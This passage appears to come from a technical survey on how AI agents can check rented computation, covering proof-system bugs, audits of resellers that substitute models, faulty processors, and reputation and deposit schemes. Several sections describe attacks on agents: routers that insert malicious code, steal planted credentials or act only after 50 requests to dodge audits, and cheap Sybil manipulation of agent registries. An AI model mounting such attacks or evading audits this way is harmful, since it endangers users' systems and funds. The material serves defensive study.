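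The attack puts the hash function inside the program, so the program can calculate the random point at which the verifier will test its output. For example, suppose the provider claims that the program's output is (1, 1), which corresponds to the polynomial 1 + 0x. If the program calculates that the test will take place at x = 3, it can output (4, 3) instead, which corresponds to the polynomial 4 − x. Both polynomials equal 1 at x = 3, so the false claim passes the test, and the provider can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

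The attacker needs influence over the program. The agent in the example specifies a published neural network, which has no reason to compute that hash, so the attack doesn't apply directly. But the three researchers also showed that for any program and any desired output, they could write a second program that always behaves like the first and for which they could "prove" that output. Because the two programs behave identically, testing would never reveal the problem. An agent should therefore use tools it trusts to translate its program into the form the proof system uses, and refuse any version the provider supplies.

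Designers can reduce the risk by choosing a hash that is too complex for any program the system accepts to compute. This is harder for general-purpose systems, which are meant to accept almost any program.

### Missing constraints

A more ordinary failure occurs when the equations in a proof don't fully describe the computation. Developers call the set of equations a circuit and each equation a constraint.

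An integer model might use division with a remainder to scale numbers down. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2, the provider proves that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2. The circuit also needs a constraint that the remainder is less than 5. Without it, the provider can claim that the answer is 2 with remainder 7, or 0 with remainder 17. Both satisfy the equation, so the proof system accepts them. Its soundness theorem still holds, because the provider proved the statement in the circuit, but that statement left out a condition needed for correct division.

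Ordinary tests seldom find this kind of mistake, because an honest provider's numbers also satisfy the incomplete circuit. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in proof systems and the applications built on them. Most were in circuits, and nearly all of those were missing constraints. In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, found that one wrong operator in a library had turned a constraint into a simple assignment. Anyone could have used the flaw to withdraw other people's money, and the developers used it themselves to move the funds to safety.

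### Bugs in general-purpose provers

Writing a circuit for each program is slow and error-prone, so many developers use a zkVM, a general-purpose prover whose circuit imitates a whole processor. They write an ordinary program, and the zkVM proves that the imitated processor ran it. Specialists can concentrate on one circuit, but a single mistake in it affects every program the zkVM proves.

RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM, was missing a constraint in three versions from 2025. This let a dishonest provider make some instructions use the same number twice instead of two different numbers. Suppose a program subtracts the pass mark of 450 from a model's score of 440, and the model passes if the result is zero or more. The correct result is −10, so the model should fail. If the provider makes the subtraction use 450 for both numbers, the result is 0, and the model passes with a valid proof.

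Another zkVM, SP1, had several errors, including a flaw in the flag that marks a computation as complete. Succinct, which makes SP1 and VEIL, fixed them in January 2025. Flaws in that flag are especially dangerous for an agent that requests a long test run, because a program that stops early may never reach the tests that fail.

*Arguzz* (2025), by Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, automates the search for these bugs. It generates programs whose correct results are known, injects faults into the prover at chosen points, and checks whether the verifier still accepts. The researchers tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug was in RISC Zero, whose code auditors had already examined, and it earned a $50,000 bounty.

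Published proof systems can also contain bugs. Zcash, a private digital currency, launched in 2016 with a proof system from the research literature. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that some of the public parameters would have let anyone create counterfeit coins. The company fixed the flaw that October and announced it the following February. It saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it could not be completely sure because the proofs hide the transactions.

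### Conjectures and hash functions

Some proof systems are less secure than their advertised soundness error suggests because that figure depends on a conjecture. Many hash-based systems apply an error-correcting code to the data and spot-check the result. If the code makes the data four times as long, each spot-check misses a false proof with probability about 1/4 under an optimistic conjecture, so 50 checks give a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians could prove only a probability of about 1/2 per check, which requires 100 checks for the same soundness error.

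The conjecture halves the number of checks and makes proofs smaller, so many developers relied on it. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved several of these conjectures in their strongest form in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Their result doesn't provide a way to forge a proof in a deployed system, but it removes the justification for the most optimistic settings. With 50 checks, the proved bound is only 2⁻⁵⁰, and at the hashing prices Thaler cites, 2⁵⁰ hashes cost about $3. An agent should check whether a quoted soundness error comes from a theorem or a conjecture, and prefer settings that rest on a theorem even if the proof is larger.

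Hash functions carry a similar uncertainty because nobody has proved that any of those in use is secure. Confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks. SHA-256 has withstood more than two decades of attacks. Poseidon dates from 2019 and was designed for proof systems because it needs few constraints. Like most hash functions, it repeats a scrambling step many times. The Ethereum Foundation has offered bounties for breaking versions with fewer repetitions, and by 2025 researchers had broken several. These results help measure the full function's safety margin but do not break it. For a high-stakes decision, an agent that can choose should use SHA-256, although the proof will be slower if the circuit has to compute the hash.

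### What a machine-checked proof covers

Lean can rule out mistakes in the mathematical argument. Dalal used it with Claude to check the theorems behind VEIL, and found an error that human readers had missed in thirty pages of dense mathematics. The paper claimed perfect zero knowledge for one protocol, but the protocol achieved only statistical zero knowledge, which is slightly weaker. The mistake made no practical difference.

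The formalization took one to two times as long as writing the paper, while experts formalizing a proof by hand often need ten times as long. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines to check this.

Dalal found several mistakes there. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", which changes the meaning. "For every lock there is a key" means that each lock has a key, while "there is a key for every lock" could mean that one key opens them all. Claude also defined dishonest provers that lost some of the information from earlier rounds. Lean would accept a theorem that such a prover can't cheat, but the theorem wouldn't cover a real provider, which keeps all its messages.

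A theorem is also limited by its assumptions, so one that treats the hash as an ideal random function does not rule out the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues. A proof about the protocol does not cover the circuit or the code, where most of the bugs above were. FlashProve's slower checker, written in Lean itself, narrows this gap on the verifier's side. The agent still has to trust Lean, the compiler and its own computer, and check that the statement names the right model.

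### Finding and repairing the failures

Hardware flaws are hard for outsiders to find. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both Intel's and AMD's processors, but gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is secret and undocumented. They could study AMD because it publishes more documentation and source code. The larger number of published routing attacks on AMD is therefore poor evidence that Intel's design is safer. The makers also find flaws themselves. AMD (2026) published a group of flaws in February that internal and outside audits had found, and Intel (2026) released firmware in August for high-severity flaws in TDX.

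Anyone can inspect an open-source proof system, run Arguzz on it, or compete for a bounty without buying a server or taking one apart. This makes mistakes easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

The larger difference between trusted hardware and proof systems is who has to act after someone finds a flaw. A firmware fix goes from the chip maker to the server maker and then to the machine's owner, who may be the party the agent distrusts. The agent can only refuse to use machines without the fix. If the memory encryption is at fault, the owner has to buy new hardware once a better design exists. When a proof checker has a bug, the agent can install the corrected version on its own computer without anyone's cooperation. If the circuit is missing a constraint, the provider also has to generate new proofs.

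The agent can sometimes repair past decisions too. If it kept the proofs, it can run them through the corrected checker to see whether any that it relied on exploited the bug. It can't recheck stored attestations this way, because a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. After an attack such as TEE.fail becomes public, the agent would have to repeat the jobs that matter.

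## Observed errors and substitutions in working services

In several audits of working services, a third to a half of the services tested behaved differently from the model they advertised. Some of these differences had causes other than fraud.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only a service's replies and a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to both and compares the replies character by character. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 30 percent of positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If the service runs the same model, its replies should also match the trusted copy's at about 30 percent of positions. If they match at only 20 percent, the test statistic is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, instead of about zero. The auditor compares the trusted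 copy with itself many times to learn how large a value chance alone can produce.

A test's power is the probability that it flags a service that differs. Simulated audits with ten replies to each of 25 prompts had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden pattern in their choice of words). Power was probably lower in the real audits, which used a stricter threshold and accepted two levels of numerical precision as honest.

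In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models, from nine companies. They flagged 11. The threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so chance would explain one of these at most. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed and so did three of Amazon's, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers shared nothing with the companies before publication.)

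Auditors found that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Perplexity may have served a different model, or it may have run the right weights at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested. A lower temperature could explain why three of its replies to one prompt all named the same publisher and year, whereas replies from the original weights varied.

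### Honest settings that look like fraud

The test is weak against a provider that mixes models. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantized copy produced 20 percent of the replies, the test detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, no higher than its false-alarm rate.

*API-TAIL* handles such mixtures better. It calculates how unlikely each reply is under the advertised model, then picks the one temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. Fitting the temperature removes differences that affect every reply, such as an undisclosed temperature setting. The test then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations less likely than expected. For 200 long replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, it flags the service if there are more than five such replies.

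With 200 requests, the method detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It never detected the substitution in another combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform.

The same experiments show that an honest service can easily fail an audit. Qwen's developer appears to apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. When the researchers did not list such penalties as acceptable settings, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of audits with short replies. Another service, which openly adds its own system prompt (instructions placed before the customer's), failed 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones.

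Software bugs can do more damage than either. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, compared how companies that host Kimi K2 handle tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference implementation. A host running the right weights can still garble tool calls, because separate software translates the model's text into requests.

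Karvonen and colleagues also describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic had nothing to gain from these errors. In the model-switching example, a similar bug could make a good new version fail its evaluation.

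### Resellers of well-known models

Customers have less information for judging unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't, and found their addresses in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

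The researchers audited eight models at each of three popular resellers using LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46 percent, the closest match was not the advertised model. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of cases without a substitution and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms among the 11 mismatches is less than one. However, the trials covered only six endpoints.

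The GPT-5 sold by two resellers looked like GLM-4, a small open-weight model, which fits with sellers cutting costs. But in four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, and a seller would be unlikely to make that substitution to save money.

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8 percent of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's official service, but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. This was the largest loss of accuracy on medical questions, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish its cause. LLMmap matched all three resellers' endpoints to the right model, so an agent that checked only the model's identity would have accepted them.

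A benchmark can also fail to reveal that a model has been substituted. One reseller's model, sold as GPT-4o-mini, resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics. An agent should therefore test a service on questions like those in its real work.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and reported silent model substitutions, bills that didn't match published prices, and poor memory in long conversations. To test memory, they stated a preference, changed it midway through a 25-turn conversation, and asked for it at the end. A gateway that drops earlier messages to save tokens could leave an agent's model without its instructions, even if the model is genuine.

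*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, covers 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, or both. The researchers chose 25 questions per model that cheaper models tend to get wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the answers with those from the official services. Nine resellers' answers differed significantly for at least one model. These nine included seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the other ten, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

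The differences ranged from slight to severe. At one cheap reseller, Opus 5 answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 percent at Anthropic. Another flagged service ran the model inside what looked like a coding assistant, which may have changed its answers. A third failed only because its model refused more questions.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. One reseller that had passed now answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly on some requests, and on others replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. Sending part of the traffic to an older model would produce this pattern. An agent can't rely on last month's audit, or assume that two requests to the same address reach the same model.

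| Audit | Services | Differed from the advertised model | Power of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints from nine hosting companies | 11 (35%) | Median of 77% in simulations with quantized and watermarked models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints from three resellers | 11 (46%) | 95% for complete swaps |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers | 9 (45%) | If the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaces Astra: 100% for a complete swap, 78% for half of the answers, 4% for a quarter |
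| *API-TAIL* | 26 endpoints with no sign of unusual settings | None | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, for swaps of 10% of the answers |

None of the researchers picked services at random, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole market. The last row, for instance, leaves out ten endpoints that used very low precision, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature.

### Intermediaries that alter messages

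Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought on sites such as Taobao, and 400 free ones for outright attacks. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2 percent of the total, inserted malicious code. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, 17 accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted account.

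*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that this is a count of routers, not of the agents that received altered responses. A single popular router could affect more agents than hundreds of obscure ones. Many agents would also run whatever they received. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as bait and recorded 401 sessions in which a coding agent could act without asking its user.

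Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 2 percent of intermediaries insert such code, a random group of 20 would include none of them about two times in three. The requests also contained no passwords or long histories that might trigger an attack.

In the first round, four resellers returned a total of 30 tool calls although the request had forbidden them, and 24 of these came from one reseller. The official services returned none, and the resellers returned none in the second round. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and the fault may lie with the resellers or their suppliers. In either case, an agent should enforce its own permissions instead of relying on the service to follow them.

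Three resellers also reported about 4,400 input tokens for a question that the official service counted as 36. They may have added hidden instructions, which would mean the model answered a different input from the one the agent sent, or they may simply have inflated the count. One of them included the extra tokens on its bill.

### Processors that compute wrongly

Some false results come from faulty processors rather than dishonesty or faulty software. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google describe processor cores that occasionally give wrong answers without any error signal. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting, so the data looked fine on that core but decrypted to gibberish on others. Repeating a job on the same machine can therefore repeat the error.

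Meta found hundreds of faulty processors in its data centers, as Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues report in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). One processor had a core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156. A program that used this type of calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty, and their contents went missing from a database. The core did many other calculations correctly, so a quick test could easily have missed the defect.

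Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in every 10,000 processors were faulty, based on tests of more than a million at Alibaba. At that rate, an agent that rents 25 single-processor machines has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least one faulty processor. Most jobs on a faulty processor would still produce correct results, because the defects usually affect only certain instructions and data.

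Training large models exposes more of these faults because thousands of GPUs work together for weeks. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, not counting any that went unnoticed.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service and compared these runs with runs on healthy machines. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but some runs ended with different weights, and some showed sudden jumps in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An agent that judges a training run only by its final score might miss the smaller errors.

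Attestation does not protect against hardware faults. Running the job again on different hardware would usually expose the error, and a proof of computation would fail if the fault had changed the output. Because of these faults, an agent that already trusts its provider still has reason to repeat an important job on another machine.

### What volunteer computing found

Volunteer computing projects have dealt with both faulty and dishonest machines since the 1990s. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, paid its members nothing but ranked them by how much work they did. The ranking was enough motive for some members to alter the software and claim credit for work they hadn't done.

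SETI@home responded by sending the same data to more than one computer and comparing the results. BOINC, the general-purpose software that grew out of it, lets each project decide how many matching results to require. BOINC can also limit the copies to computers with similar processors and operating systems, so that correct results are more likely to match exactly.

Running every job twice halves the useful work a project can do. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, which Anderson describes in *BOINC: A Platform for Volunteer Computing* (2020). BOINC counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, such as ten, BOINC duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. A mismatch resets the count. With this method, most jobs run only once, but BOINC still duplicates every job it sends to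 new or unreliable computers.

Kondo, Araujo and colleagues ran a test program on several thousand volunteers' computers for *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (2007). Many of the computers had errors from failing to read or write data, but these were infrequent on each one. Errors on different computers were not correlated, which supports comparing results between them. Error rates also changed over time, so a computer with a good record could become unreliable.

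### Cheating aimed at one decision

An agent can't use these counts to estimate the risk from a provider that cheats once, on a decision worth $50,000. Statistical audits test for changes across many replies. *API-TAIL* allows five very unusual replies in 200 before it flags Qwen3.8-27B, so a provider that falsified one decisive answer among the agent's 500 would almost certainly pass.

Auditors also send ordinary, low-stakes requests, and a provider waiting for a valuable one loses nothing by answering these honestly. If 3,000 such requests turn up no cheating, the rate for similar requests is probably below 0.1 percent, but that limit doesn't apply to a request with far more at stake. BOINC's adaptive replication has the same weakness, because a dishonest computer could return correct results until the system trusted it, then falsify an important one.

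*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) reports that at least one router in Liu and colleagues' study inserted malicious code only after 50 requests, so an auditor who stopped after 49 would have recorded it as harmless.

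## Reputation scores and deposits

A reputation score reflects only the part of a provider's past conduct that customers noticed. Someone who downloads a fake song can hear the problem at once, but a customer who receives 500 invented test scores may never find out and may give the provider the highest rating. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list three main threats to reputation systems: careless or dishonest feedback, fake raters, and users who escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name.

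### How EigenTrust weighs ratings

If all ratings count equally, a dishonest rater has as much influence as an honest one. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give more weight to raters who have good scores themselves. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where malicious members passed off decoys as real files.

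Suppose providers A, B and C sometimes hire each other. Each scores the others by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory jobs from the number of satisfactory ones, and counts a negative score as zero. It then scales its scores to add up to 1. A has a score of 8 for B and 2 for C, so it gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B has a score of 5 for A and −2 for C, so it gives all its trust to A. C has equal positive scores for both, so it gives each 0.5.

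All three start with a score of one third. In each round, a provider's new score is the sum of the ratings it received, each multiplied by the rater's current score. A's score after one round is therefore 1 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.5.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.093 |
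| Final | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

C's good opinion of B adds 0.167 to B's score in round 1 but only 0.033 in round 2, because C's own score has dropped to 0.067. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. But the scores are only relative, so some provider ranks first even if everyone cheats.

Now suppose C opens a second account, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. A still gives 0.2 to C. In every round some trust flows from A to C and none flows back, so eventually C and D hold all of it and A and B have zero.

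EigenTrust prevents this by trusting some raters from the start, such as the network's founders. In each round, part of everyone's score goes to these raters, regardless of the ratings. If A is the only pre-trusted rater and this part is 20 percent, the final scores are 0.41 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.15 for D. If A had not trusted C at all, C and D would both have zero.

The fake account still doubled C's score, which would have been 0.09 with honest ratings of A and B. The method also fails if a pre-trusted rater joins the cheats, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few such raters. In their simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake downloads even when 70 percent of members conspired, but a network for rented computing couldn't count on its members to recognize a fake result.

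### Fake raters

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. EigenTrust without pre-trusted raters is symmetric in this sense.

Symmetric reputation functions fail because an attacker with a mediocre score can create a fake account for every participant in the market and copy all the ratings between them. The copy of the best provider then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score, and the attacker owns an account tied for first place. The only symmetric function that avoids this gives everyone the same score, so it can't help anyone choose a provider.

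The agent therefore has to treat some participants differently. It can use pre-trusted raters or measure trust outward from its own position in the network. *Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, takes the second approach for online marketplaces by calculating how much trust can flow from a buyer to a seller through past successful transactions.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the same idea to payments by AI agents. In its example, two links lead from honest participants to a dishonest one, and each can carry 10 units of trust. The dishonest participant can create any number of fake accounts that claim to trust each other, but no more than 20 units can reach them. If a unit is a dollar, honest agents have at most $20 at risk.

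A payment reserves trust along its route. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit, and authorizing a typical payment cost 4 to 21 cents. Traupman warns that such flow calculations generally take a lot of computation, but AgentValve lets anyone search for a route on an ordinary computer, so the blockchain only has to check it.

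However, AgentValve limits only what an agent can lose in payments, not the $50,000 that a false pass would cost in the model-switching example.

### One large job

Even a score based entirely on honest ratings can't prevent a provider from cheating when enough money is at stake. Let m be a provider's profit per job and δ the chance that each job leads to another. The provider can expect δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) more jobs, so its future business is worth

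V = mδ/(1 − δ).

Suppose a false result gains the provider G, and someone detects it with probability p, after which nobody hires the provider again. Honesty pays only if

pV > G.

If the provider makes a profit of $5 per job and each job has a 99 percent chance of leading to another, it can expect 99 more jobs, worth $495. If cheating saves $3 and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the provider gains $3 but expects to lose about $25 in future profit, so it stays honest. But if a competitor offers it $5,000 for a false pass, cheating pays even if detection is certain. For refusing to pay more, the provider would need to expect more than 1,000 future jobs, or more than 20,000 if the chance of detection were 5 percent.

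A provider that plans to close soon has little reason to protect its reputation. This is a concern in some markets, since four of the 17 unofficial resellers in the audit described earlier closed before the researchers finished writing. A good record can even make cheating easier, because customers check proven providers less often, as BOINC does.

The inequality also assumes that a provider caught cheating can't come back. On the internet it can usually open a new account. If the future business of a new account is worth V₀, the provider loses only the difference, and honesty pays only if

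p(V − V₀) > G.

If customers treat newcomers as well as established providers, V₀ equals V, and the left side is zero. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, conclude that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. If new providers earn no profit on their first 20 jobs, starting again costs about $90 in the example above. With a 5 percent chance of detection, that deters cheating only when the gain is below $4.50, and every honest newcomer also loses the $90.

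### Deposits

A deposit can deter cheating even if the provider expects no future business. By the reasoning in Lin and Zhang's theorem, a deposit D is large enough if

pD > G.

The table shows how large the deposit must be for two different gains. The detection rates come from the earlier calculations for re-running 60 of the 500 answers.

| Chance of detection | Deposit to deter a $5 gain | Deposit to deter a $5,000 gain |
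|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than $5 | More than $5,000 |
| 95% (5% of the answers are false) | More than $5.26 | More than $5,263 |
| 12% (one answer is false) | More than $42 | More than $41,667 |

A provider paid to change one decisive answer is much harder to deter than one that runs a cheaper model, because it gains more and is less likely to be caught.

Large deposits also put honest providers at risk. If a check wrongly accuses them 1.9 percent of the time, as VeriLLM's check of internal values does at its chosen thresholds, a provider with $41,667 at stake would lose an average of about $790 per job, and no provider would accept that risk for a job that pays a few dollars. A large deposit therefore needs a check with almost no false alarms, such as an exact re-run with deterministic software.

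One deposit may cover many jobs at once, so it has to exceed the total gain from cheating on all of them. A provider that owes results to 100 customers can cheat them all and lose its $500 deposit only once. The provider also mustn't be able to withdraw the deposit before anyone has had time to find the fraud. *VeriLLM* therefore holds a provider's deposit for a fixed period after the provider leaves the network, and can still confiscate it during that time.

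A confiscated deposit may not go to the victim. Even if the agent in the example received all of a $5,000 deposit, a false pass would still leave it $45,000 short.

### Why checkers stop checking

Deposits deter cheating only if someone checks the results. Suppose a checker earns $3 for each verdict, and re-running the job costs $2. The checker makes a $1 profit if it does the work but $3 if it says "correct" without looking, and when cheating is rare, that answer is almost always right. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

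Paying checkers only for the fraud they find allows some cheating to persist. Suppose a provider can save $5 by cheating on a job and has posted a $500 deposit that goes to whoever catches it cheating. Checking slightly more than 1 percent of jobs is enough to deter it. But if each check costs $2, checkers make money only if more than one result in 250 is false. Once cheating becomes rarer than that, checkers lose money and stop, and cheating becomes profitable again. In this simple model, the share of false results settles near 0.4 percent, and a larger deposit lowers that share but never brings it to zero.

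One remedy is for the network to secretly order a provider to return a false result now and then, and pay a reward to the checker who finds it. If one job in 100 contains a planted error worth $300, checkers earn an average of $3 per check, which covers the $2 cost even if nobody cheats. The provider needs proof that it was following orders so that it keeps its deposit, and the customer must receive the correct result before acting. The scheme also fails if too many checkers share the reward. With ten of them, each earns an average of only 30 cents per check. A provider that knows about a planted error can also tip off a friend and split the money.

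The network can also audit the checkers. In *VeriLLM*, each checker commits to the internal values it computed while re-running the model. A program on the blockchain then picks some of these values at random, compares them with the provider's, and penalizes any checker whose values are too far off. A checker that didn't re-run the model has no such values to show. *VeriLLM* also sends generating and checking jobs in the same format, so that a machine can't easily tell when it could skip work without being caught.

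These audits catch laziness better than collusion. A dishonest provider could presumably send its internal values to a colluding checker, which would pass the audit without running anything. An agent can guard against this by giving its checkers some jobs whose answers it already has.

### A public registry for agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three shared registries on a blockchain for agents that have never dealt with each other. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, including re-execution, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware.

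*ERC-8004* matches the strength of the evidence to the value at risk, from low-stakes tasks like ordering pizza to high-stakes ones like medical diagnosis. It lets whoever builds the checking service set the rewards and penalties for checkers. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon after on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, although the text was still a draft. Draft status is normal in this field, where *Toward Web 4.0* found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

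For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The table summarizes their results.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
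| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no link to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of raising a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 percent, offered a service that a customer could try to use. More than half of Ethereum's entries had no description file. Zhang and colleagues put the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October 2026, but the earlier figures show that the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many working services exist.

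Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. This suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because a company could set up accounts for many independent customers. The largest groups rated many agents one after another with the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times, which also suggests automation. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

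Manipulating a score is cheap because the registry's own summary is a plain average and almost anyone can submit a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The contract accepts large negative numbers, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 helps only a little. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about a cent on Base.

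An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* was stricter in some ways. It limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorize each reviewer, but stated that Sybil attacks were still possible. The later version that Xiong and colleagues studied blocks only an agent's owner and authorized operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account.

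Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting the influence of each group of related accounts, and tying every rating to a real payment or task. Requiring a payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but a provider could pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fees. Identities are also transferable tokens, so a dishonest provider could buy one with a good history.

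The validation registry would be the most useful to an agent checking whether a particular result is genuine, but it was hardly used. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks by mid-May, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held too little data. One project reports in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum that it has submitted a live test request, with a challenge window of 24 to 48 hours.

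### Networks that rank their providers

Some networks calculate reputation from the work itself instead of asking customers. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which several machines answer the same question with different models, then judge each other's answers two at a time. Judgments from machines with good records count for more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this method chose the right answer 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote among the same models.

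New machines have to pass test questions before they can join, and they put their reputation at stake when they judge. The computing needed for the tests makes each fake identity more expensive. After each round, the network updates a machine's reputation with the formula

new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × latest accuracy.

Suppose α is 0.9 and a machine has a reputation of 0.95. If it cheats once and the network gives it zero for accuracy, its reputation falls to 0.855. Eleven perfect rounds bring it back above 0.95. A high α protects honest machines from one unlucky result, but it also keeps the reputation penalty for a single profitable fraud small.

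A machine's reputation on Fortytwo also depends partly on how well it agrees with the others, so a large enough group of colluding machines could make honest ones look inaccurate. The network is designed to find the best answer, whichever model produced it. That is useful to an agent with a science question, but not to the agent in the example, which needs to know how one particular model answers.

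### Choosing a provider and deciding how much to check

Reputation is most useful before a job starts. An agent can use it to avoid providers that others have caught cheating, and to decide how often to check the rest. The agent's own records are the best source, because nobody else can add fake ratings to them. Ratings from customers it already trusts are the next best, and a public average from unknown accounts is of very little use.

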